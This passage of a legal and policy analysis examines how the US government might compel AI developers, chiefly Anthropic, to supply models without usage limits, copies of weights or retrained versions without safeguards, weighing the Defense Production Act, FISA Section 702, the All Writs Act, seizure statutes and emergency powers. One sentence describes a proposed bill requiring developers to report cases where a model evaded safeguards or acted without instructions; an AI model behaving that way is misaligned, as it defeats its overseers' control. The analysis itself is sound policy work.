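The guidance mainly concerns truthfulness and political bias, so it does not put the "any lawful use" term into effect. It could still help officials who want fewer safeguards. MeriTalk reports that officials may ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy and for information on training, content moderation and safeguards. If the Pentagon sends written notice that a model's answer appears to break the principles, the vendor has fifteen business days to respond. Officials are to treat the terms as material,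 which gives them grounds to act if the vendor fails to correct a violation.

This procedure is more useful to the Pentagon as a source of information than as a way to challenge refusals, since an official who knows which filter blocks a request can ask the company to change it. An official might also try to use the procedure against a model that refuses a factual question about weapons, by arguing that a refusal is not a truthful answer. That reading would be strained, because a model can decline to answer without taking a political side or stating anything false.

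### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon maintains that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. The military already answers to Congress and the courts, which limit what it can do, while a company answers to its owners and may not know the circumstances in which a commander needs its product. If every supplier had its own rules, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task, possibly in the middle of an operation.

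This argument is strongest when a company's objection is political. Anthropic knows no more than a judge or a member of Congress about how much surveillance a democracy should permit. But its objection to autonomous weapons concerns what its product can do reliably, which a manufacturer normally knows better than its customer. Buyers of aircraft and medicines accept operating limits from manufacturers for the same reason.

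Developers can also point to ordinary commercial practice, in which a seller may decline a sale or attach conditions to it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Anthropic dispute as part of a growing tension between such conditions and the government's expectation that it can use what it buys for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere and has eight other suppliers. But sellers are less free to attach conditions if officials punish a refusal with more than the loss of the contract.

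The Pentagon's case also depends on the government managing the risks that it no longer lets the developer manage. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's memorandum, argues that "any lawful use" shifts this responsibility to the government while the memorandum weakens the government's own controls. Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department would have a stronger case for rejecting the developer's limits if it tested its models rigorously.

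Rozenshtein has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or a company. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast a change of defense secretary, whereas the Pentagon and a company can rewrite their contract in private. It would also address the Pentagon's objection that nobody elected the companies. However, Congress has been slow to act.

Congress legislates on these terms mainly through the annual defense authorization bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version for fiscal 2027 would create a program to record and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the version the committee approved in June also contained a framework for deploying AI models faster.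 Neither provision would decide whether a vendor may restrict lawful uses of its models.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that a less prominent provision in both the House and Senate bills would make "government purpose rights" the default. In existing defense contracts, these rights let the government use, alter and copy software for its own purposes and share it with other contractors for government work. If the new default covered commercial AI models, the Pentagon could obtain much of what it would get from a copy of the weights. That is uncertain, because the Senate bill defines the rights more narrowly and does not address how they would apply to commercial suppliers further down the supply chain.

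Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill in October 2026 for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. As Vincent describes it, a developer would have to disclose who has access to its model weights and report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. It would also have to report any theft of weights within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn a great deal about how developers protect and control their models, but the bill's reporting rules would not require it to tell developers how the military uses them.

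None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its authorization bill on July 22, by 216 votes to 212 according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), or 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version, mainly over the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress returned after the November elections with little time to agree on a joint text. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected the bill and the defense budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts closely.

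## Testing a demand against the US Defense Production Act

If a developer refuses the Pentagon's terms, the government's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. No order under the Act forcing an AI developer to supply a model appears to be public, so any forecast must be based on the statute, its regulations and how presidents have applied them to other goods.

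### The three titles still in force

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War with seven titles and let four of them lapse in 1953, including one that allowed the president to requisition property. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I lets the government compel companies. Title III funds industries that the armed forces depend on, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for work under the Act in fiscal 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Officials could use Title III to help a developer build computing capacity for military customers, but the developer could turn the money down.

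Title VII contains the act's definitions and expiry clause, and lets the government collect information from companies. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing firms plan together with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 President Trump authorized the defense secretary to use such agreements to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

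The Act defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used this expanding definition to subsidize favored industries. The objection matters less for a Pentagon order, because a model for the armed forces serves national defense under any definition.

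### What Title I authorizes

The central provision is section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4511). The first clause of subsection (a) lets the president require a company to perform contracts he considers necessary for national defense ahead of its other work. To secure that priority, he can also require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. The second clause lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate.

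The government uses the priority power constantly. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites a finding by Congress's audit office that agencies issued more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders between fiscal 2018 and 2024. Allocation is much rarer. Rozenshtein's two examples are the rationing of aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War and the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

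He groups compelled acceptance with allocation as part of the broader, largely untested authority. But the statute places compelled acceptance in the priority clause, "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A developer could argue that the power therefore only stops a company from escaping priority by declining an order, and does not let the government commission new products. Government lawyers would point to the words that follow, which cover anyone "capable" of the work. Congress did not limit the power to companies already selling the item.

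Subsection (b) of section 101 requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense only if he uses the section to control the material's "general distribution" in the civilian market. An order for one model for the Pentagon would not do that, so the government would not need the finding. The Congressional Research Service reads the requirement more broadly, describing such a finding as a condition for any use of Title I.

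Commerce Department regulations follow the narrower reading and require the scarcity finding only for control of the civilian market. But under a separate policy in the regulations, officials should use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the normal economy. A developer could cite this policy against an allocation order for a model, because copying a model does not use up a scarce supply. The computing power that runs it can be scarce, so the policy fits an order for data-center capacity much better. The government could reply that the executive branch can change its own policy and that Congress put no shortage test in subsection (a).

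The Pentagon cannot use all of these powers alone. A 2012 executive order delegates the president's authority over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon place priority orders. The Pentagon could therefore send a developer an ordinary priority order itself, but it would need Commerce or the president to set aside the usual grounds for refusal or to allocate the developer's services.

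### From order to refusal

Under the Commerce Department's rules, in 15 C.F.R. Part 700, a priority order is a "rated order". It must include a rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules. A DO rating puts the order ahead of all unrated work. A DX rating, which the Pentagon's leaders reserve for programs of the highest priority, puts the order ahead of DO orders too.

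A supplier must normally accept a rated order. It has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, though an emergency order can shorten this to hours. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

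The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company could therefore place a rated order with that company, which would have to fill it ahead of other customers' orders if capacity ran short.

The rules list five situations in which a supplier may reject a rated order, as long as it treats customers alike.

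| Ground for rejection | Possible use by an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | The Pentagon refuses the usage policy |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | The developer sells hosted access and has never delivered weights |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The Pentagon asks for an unreleased internal model |
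| The buyer, if it is not the government, makes the item itself | A contractor with a similar model places the order |
| Filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order | An export control forbids the delivery |

Commerce can override these grounds for refusal by directing a supplier to accept the order. The grounds still matter because an official who wants an override has to ask Commerce for a specific decision, which creates a record and gives the developer something definite to challenge.

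A company can ask Commerce for an exception on grounds such as exceptional hardship, and can appeal if Commerce refuses, but it has to comply in the meantime. Willful refusal to comply is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, whose executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

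Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein agrees and notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. But an early win would help a developer much less if it had already handed over its weights, because a judge cannot undo what officials have learned from them.

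The Act also protects companies that comply. If a rated order delays another customer's delivery, that customer cannot win damages for the delay, even if a court later finds the rated order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that informal government requests to put military work first could also excuse an aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, for late deliveries to an airline. A developer that gives the Pentagon priority without a written order might therefore be protected from other customers' claims for delay.

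A DO rating on a contract is poor evidence of coercion, because the Pentagon routinely puts these ratings on its contracts and most of the companies welcome the business. Stronger evidence would be a written rejection by the developer, a Commerce directive overriding that rejection, or a request for a restraining order.

### Priority access

The government has its firmest footing here, since agencies already use the priority power to buy software and information technology services, as Rozenshtein notes.

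The developer could object that it cannot meet the date, or that the order would delay rated work it has already accepted. The government could answer the second objection with a DX rating. The developer could also insist on its ordinary terms of service, including any ban on weapons work.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The dispute is whether Claude without its usage policy is an existing product on new terms or a new product. The California court found that the policy for military work is purely contractual, which supports the government because dropping the policy would leave the model's weights unchanged.

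Under the Commerce rules, the developer has a good first objection if the buyer will not meet its regular terms. The rules forbid a supplier to treat the government worse than comparable customers, which implies that those customers' terms are the starting point. But a developer that makes many exceptions to a policy would find it harder to call that policy a regular term. Anthropic weakened its claim that its ban on weapons design applies to everyone when it left the ban out of its requests to the Pentagon.

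The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means price, credit and delivery, not rules about what a customer may do with the product afterward. It could also ask Commerce to override this ground for refusing the order, or rely on the allocation clause instead. Rozenshtein thinks that clause's breadth arguably favors the government, though Bullock does not consider either side's argument "a slam dunk".

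The allocation clause may help the government less than this suggests. When officials rationed metal during the Korean War, their conditions mostly governed the factories that received it and what those factories could make with it. A power to attach conditions to a distribution does not obviously include a power to remove the supplier's own conditions. However, the clause does not specify whom the conditions may bind, and a court might hesitate to add a limit that Congress left out.

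Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), pointed out that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. The government's closest precedent is from California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to keep gas and electricity flowing to utilities whose suppliers feared they would not be paid. This overrode the suppliers' normal concern about credit but did not change what anyone could do with the gas.

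In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Warren and Kim sided with the developer on the Act's purpose. The two Democrats, who hold senior positions on the committee that oversees the Act, said Congress had passed it to mobilize industry for emergencies and national security. The Pentagon could accept that and still claim that obtaining a military model serves this purpose. The statement also reflects what two senators thought in 2026 and isn't evidence of what Congress intended in 1950.

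### A copy of the weights

Weights are harder to classify because they already exist but most leading developers do not sell them. The Act's definition of "materials" helps the government because it covers products and items of supply, along with technical information ancillary to their use. A model file fits at least one of these descriptions, and the developer can copy it.

The strength of a demand for weights depends partly on what the developer already supplies. Anthropic already delivers its government model, so it would struggle to claim that it never supplies weights. A rated order for another copy on the same terms would look like an order for an existing product. If the order also let the Pentagon alter the copy, it would raise the same dispute as a demand to drop the usage policy. OpenAI is better placed to refuse because it serves the Pentagon only from the cloud.

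James Baker's reading of the Act supports OpenAI here. He wrote that if Congress meant to make companies accept orders for products they do "not ordinarily supply", the law should state this clearly. A cloud-only developer makes weights but does not ordinarily supply them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take a broader view, that the government can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. If those agencies are right, the government could easily make a developer accept an order for weights it already stores on its own servers.

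The developer's best argument comes from the Act's history. The 1950 Act covered the taking of private property in a separate title, with its own compensation rules, and Congress let that title lapse. The developer could argue that Title I therefore covers contracts and the distribution of goods, and cannot be used as a substitute for requisition. The Pentagon would answer that it is placing an order and paying for it, like any other customer. But there would be no market price to go by, since a leading developer almost never sells a permanent, unrestricted copy of its best model.

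The Act's allocation power fits the computers that run a model better than it fits the model file. The Act's definition of facilities covers buildings and services relating to their use, and the Commerce rules let officials order a company to reserve capacity for rated orders. The Pentagon could try to reserve part of a data center under these rules and run its copy of the model there.

On balance, the government has a reasonable case against a developer that already delivers models to military networks, but a doubtful one against a developer that has always kept its weights in-house. A company that wants to protect its weights therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason never to hand over a first copy.

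### A model retrained without safeguards

A retrained model would have new weights and different behavior, so it looks much more like a new product than the same model on new contract terms does.

Government lawyers would start from the Act's definition of services, which includes work needed to develop a "critical technology item". Because the president can designate a technology as critical, the lawyers could describe retraining as such a service and the developer as the company most capable of providing it. They could also cite President Trump's use of the Act in March 2020 to direct General Motors to produce ventilators, which it had never sold. However, General Motors was already preparing to make them with a partner and did not contest the order, so no court decided whether an unwilling company would have had to obey.

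Courts may also want clearer authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, they are skeptical when the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance based on ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The best reply is that the Act is expressly about directing the economy for national defense, so Congress clearly meant to authorize some compulsion. For the same reason, the Pentagon would have a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, when it relied on a general procedural statute. Neither point settles whether the government can compel a company to redesign a product against the company's own judgment.

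The developer could also object on free-speech grounds. If a company makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove refusals forces it to express values it rejects. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites with a message she opposed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized some algorithmic curation as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle goes.

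The government would argue that only users on a classified network see the model's output, and that they know the Pentagon ordered the model that way. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters. The Court reasoned that law schools did not endorse recruiters by hosting them. This argument is strong for a model that sorts supply data, but weaker if engineers would have to write new training material telling the model to help with tasks the company considers wrong, because writing is closer to the web designer's work than to hosting recruiters.

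Dodge also told the AP that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. The Act's liability protection would address part of that concern, because the developer could argue that it is not liable for harm that results from compliance. But the protection would not prevent the harm or the damage to the company's reputation.

The priority clause excludes contracts of employment, so even a valid order binds the company but not its engineers, who could resign. Because rival developers compete for the same engineers, the threat of resignations might protect a developer better than its legal arguments.

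The Pentagon could avoid some of these problems by asking for a version with fewer safeguards that the developer has already made for testing. That version would be an existing product in the ordinary sense, but the developer could reply that it made the version only for its own use. This argument would be weaker if the developer had given copies to government testers in the previous two years, although a free loan for evaluation may not count as filling an order. The rules were not written with such a case in mind, so neither officials nor developers could be sure how they apply.

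### Reports from developers

The government has used the Act on AI developers once, to get information. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden relied on Title VII to require reports from companies training the most powerful models. Under Section 4.2, companies had to report their training activities, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. The order set a provisional threshold based on computing power, high enough to exempt nearly every model then in use. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that developers were about to start sharing safety test results.

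Under the duty, officials would have learned what each company had, which a government would want to know before asking for more. The duty did not require anyone to hand over a model.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the Act beyond its text and history because reporting on model tests was unrelated to the Act's traditional goals of raising production, stockpiling goods or buying them ahead of other customers. The government could answer that Title VII lets the president collect information to administer the Act, and that officials cannot plan military use of AI without knowing what industry can make. But this answer is stronger for questions about capacity than for questions about safety tests, which served mainly to regulate risk.

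No court ruled on the point before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not reach AI at all. Rozenshtein also stresses that a Title I order would go much further than the reporting duty, and finds it ironic that Republicans had attacked the milder measure as overreach.

### Expiry and reform

Trump has since spoken of the Act as a way to control AI companies. In June 2026 a reporter asked whether he would use it on leading developers, and he said he would consider it but might not have to, according to *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. On September 14 he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Four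 days later, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump had named the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws as sources of power to rein in AI threats. Experts warned in the same report that nobody had tested such tools on the most advanced models.

Different rules in the Act apply to reining in a company than to obtaining its model for the armed forces. An order restricting sales of a model to the public could amount to control of its general distribution in the civilian market. The president might then have to find that the model was scarce, a description that does not fit software well. His lawyers could try to avoid this requirement by describing hosted access as a service, because subsection (b) mentions only materials. Trump's remarks show that he regards the Act as available for AI, but not that he plans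 to use it to obtain a model.

Whether he can use it depends partly on the date. Most of the Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress later revived it until September 30, 2026. Phillips described it in mid-September as set to expire in December. This suggests a short extension, perhaps tied to the government's temporary funding, which ends on December 11 according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Anyone assessing an order from December or later needs to check first whether Title I was in force on the day officials issued it.

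The 2025 lapse shows how an expiry would limit the Act. Ramish and colleagues explain that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones. Suppliers still had to carry out rated contracts signed before the lapse, and agencies could arguably place new rated orders under contracts that already allowed for repeated orders. The Act's protection from liability has no expiry date.

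A lapse would therefore matter most to a developer that does not yet have a rated contract, because the Pentagon could not issue it a new compulsory order under the Act. A developer that already holds a broad rated contract might have to keep accepting orders under that contract. The Commerce rules also cite older military supply statutes that do not expire with the Act, so a lapse would weaken the government's power to compel developers without eliminating it.

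A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion bill as of August 13.

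The new condition would block an order based only on the president's view of what national defense requires, such as the one Hegseth threatened. But it would not be hard to meet, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority, and dozens are in force at any time, the oldest since 1979. Still, a developer could argue in court that the order did not address the emergency cited, an argument it has no basis to make under the present law.

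In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment with similar changes, apparently to the annual defense bill, judging by its file name. It would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that defense needs required it. This limit, too, would not apply to an order from the Pentagon for its own use.

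Neither text appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. Based on their published provisions, neither would settle whether a developer must supply weights or retrain a model. A short extension would also leave those questions open, so the government could still issue an order and the developer could still ask a judge to block it.

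## Checking other US powers: surveillance directives, court orders and seizure

The government can try other laws if the Defense Production Act lapses or a judge reads it narrowly. It can order communications companies to help with surveillance, ask a court to order technical help, and sometimes take private property or use it without permission. Most of these powers are less suited to AI models than the Defense Production Act is.

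### How a surveillance directive works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the nearest American equivalent of China's duty to assist intelligence work, though it covers far less. Since 2008, intelligence agencies have used it to collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

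The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write a certification setting out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews it in secret and can approve it for up to a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court does not approve each target. Officials then send companies written directives, which require them to provide the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection and to keep the work secret. The government pays for the help. A company can ask the court to set a directive aside, and the government can ask the court to enforce one.

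Before 2024, the law covered phone companies, email and messaging services, and "remote computing" services, which store or process data for the public. That April Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. The definition in the U.S. Code excludes only providers that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, objects that the kind of company Congress had in mind remains classified. Senator Mark Warner proposed limiting the new category to that kind of company, but his limit does not appear to have become law.

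A developer that offers a chatbot to the public almost certainly qualifies, because it processes and stores its users' messages. Under the 2024 wording, a developer that serves only businesses probably qualifies too. A laboratory that publishes weights but runs no service has no user messages to hand over.

Even if a developer counts as a provider, an agency may use Section 702 only to acquire foreign intelligence by targeting non-Americans abroad. A company incorporated in the US normally counts as an American for this purpose, so the agency cannot target the developer itself. It could demand a foreign user's prompts and the model's answers, but the weights are not a message to or from that user.

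The words "facilities" and "assistance" could plausibly cover an engineer's work to extract a target's messages, or a change to the system that stores them, but not retraining a model to design weapons, since that would not acquire anyone's messages. In this respect a directive is narrower than the technical notices available in Britain and Australia. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists countering weapons proliferation as one of the collection categories. Under that category, an agency might read a foreign scientist's conversations with an American chatbot, but it would not get the chatbot for its own scientists to use. The closest it could come to obtaining weights would be collecting a foreign target's own model stored with an American cloud company.

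### Yahoo's refusal and the 2026 lapse

In 2007, Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued mainly that the surveillance violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014). The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008, and a review court upheld the decision that August.

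By then Yahoo had already begun complying under threat of contempt, because the court had refused to suspend its order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo's general counsel later said the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day, PBS reported. A large AI developer could afford that for a while, but a court can keep raising contempt fines until the company complies.

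A developer asked for its weights would have a better argument than Yahoo had, because it could deny that the statute covers the demand. It would still have to make that argument in secret. Yahoo lost its case in 2008, but the public did not learn that it was the company involved until 2013. The lack of any known directive to an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continues. The court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, and the transition rules keep them valid for their full year, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Directives that companies already hold also remain binding, and the court can still punish a company that disobeys its orders. In 2008, the court ruled in Yahoo's case that a directive could outlast the law that authorized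 it.

A developer that had never received a directive before June might be harder to compel, because the transition rules preserve directives already "issued". The government could reply that the court's approval in March also covers new directives. Defense One (2026) described similar doubt about whether agencies could add targets after a lapse. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially but that Congress should act soon, before companies began to refuse (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), relaying The Intercept).

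Negotiators had not decided by November 18 whether to include a renewal in the defense authorization bill. Without a renewal, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the certifications expire, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such an order can also require a company's help, but only with surveillance.

### The Apple cases

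Outside intelligence work, the government has tried to get engineering help through the ordinary courts. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court weighed how closely the company was connected to the case, how much work the order involved, and whether the FBI could manage without the company's help.

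In February 2016 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to order Apple to bypass the passcode on a drug suspect's iPhone. Apple already knew how to get past the passcode on the phone's older operating system, so it would not have had to write new software. Orenstein still ruled that the All Writs Act did not let him issue the order. Congress had required phone companies to build networks that police could tap but had exempted "information services", and it had since debated wider duties without adopting them. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein).

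Orenstein added that he would have refused even if he had the power. Apple had done nothing to help the suspect or to obstruct the investigation. He counted both the hours of work and being forced to do it as burdens on Apple. The government appealed, then dropped the case in April after someone gave investigators the passcode.

The California case did involve new software. It concerned a phone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode, which meant writing a version of the phone's operating system without the features that blocked repeated guesses. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the Act did not authorize such an order and that forcing its engineers to write code violated its freedom of speech. The day before the hearing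 in March 2016, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way to get into the phone. A week later, the government had the data and asked the judge to withdraw the order.

No appeals court therefore ruled on whether a judge can make a company weaken its own product. Orenstein's opinion binds no other judge, though a developer would cite it. The Pentagon's more basic problem is that an order under the All Writs Act has to support something already before a court, such as a search warrant. A military unit that wants help designing weapons has no such case. Investigators might get a warrant for a model's weights as evidence of a crime, but that would not entitle them to give the weights to the armed forces for daily use.

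### Seizing a plant

The Defense Production Act's requisition power, Title II, lapsed in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, and Congress has not restored it. It had let the president take equipment, supplies, materials and facilities for defense if the need was urgent, no other source could meet it, and the government had exhausted other ways to get them on fair terms. If Title II were still in force, the government could argue that model weights are supplies.

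Two older laws still let the government seize the factories of companies that refuse its orders. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for nuclear weapons agencies. If the company refuses, the president can take over and run its plant, mine or other facility. A provision in the military title of the US Code, formerly numbered section 2538, is similar but applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. Both require fair compensation.

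Section 18 is the more dangerous of the two for a developer because the president can use it without a war or a declared emergency. However, it covers orders for "articles", a term that may not include AI models. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. Another court could read a military supply law differently, but a developer would have a serious argument that the president cannot order its model under section 18. If that argument failed, the government could take over a data center with the weights on its servers. To have a working model, it would also need the encryption keys and people who could operate the system.

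Section 706 of the Communications Act, another old power, lets the president take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, again with compensation. The power fits cables and exchanges well, but a data center that only runs models is a doubtful case, although the law also covers equipment and services "incidental" to transmission.

A president might try to seize a developer without relying on a statute. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills this way in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, leaving the companies' managers to run them for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of either of the two seizure statutes it might have used. It called one of them, Title II, "much too cumbersome".

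Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* has become the standard test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. A developer would argue that a seizure today belongs in the weakest category because Congress ended the requisition power a year after the ruling. The government could answer that Congress let the power lapse without forbidding seizures, which might move the case into the uncertain category. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which fell in that category, the Court upheld a president's handling of Iranian claims partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Congress has no comparable record of accepting presidential seizures of software.

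### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, which affects what a seizure would cost. The government would still need a statute authorizing the seizure, because the amendment itself gives no power to take property. Model weights would probably count as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

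Courts normally measure compensation by what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. As with requisition in China, a developer that keeps its original may lose little, perhaps no more than a license fee. If the copy leaked, the loss could approach the value of the business, since competitors could run the model without paying for it. Taking over the whole company would cost the government far more. When the army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for the temporary loss of its customers as well as for the building and machines.

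A federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, leads to a similar result without a seizure. If the government, or a contractor acting with its authorization, uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without a license, the owner can sue the government for reasonable compensation but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The law does not require anyone to hand over a file, so the government cannot use it to obtain weights that a developer keeps on its own servers.

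Once the Pentagon has a copy of a model, as it does with Claude, officials could install it on more machines or alter it. If copyright protects the weights, the developer could sue only for money. It is unsettled whether copyright does protect them, because US law requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. Using a model for a forbidden purpose may breach the contract without infringing copyright. For a breach, the claims court that hears most federal contract disputes usually awards money rather than ordering an agency to stop.

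A developer can win an infringement case against the government and still receive little money. The US Navy installed a German company's 3D graphics program, BS Contact Geo, on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking its use as agreed. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, an appeals court held in 2021 that this was infringement. The company had asked for many millions of dollars, but the claims court awarded $154,400, largely because few people had used the program. A court might apply the same reasoning to a developer whose model was used by a small weapons team.

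### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has the broadest wording of these laws. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, the president can block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. The government reads "interest" broadly, which might worry a developer with foreign shareholders. But shareholders do not normally own a company's property, and a court would probably want a more direct foreign claim to the model's weights.

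Even if the president found such a claim, he would mostly gain the power to freeze property or forbid a transaction. The Act lets him confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreigners or foreign states involved, which excludes an American developer. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs imposed under the Act, so judges are now less likely to read large new powers into its general verbs.

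The Act is better suited to cutting a developer off from foreign customers or investors. Officials could use that to pressure a developer, but not to compel it to deliver a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Act for a plan to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

### The case for and against nationalization

Congress could fill these gaps with a new law, as it has for other technologies. A 1916 statute allowed President Wilson to take control of the railroads in 1917, and the owners got them back in 1920. In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. A similar law for AI would put the president in Jackson's strongest category, though the government would still owe compensation.

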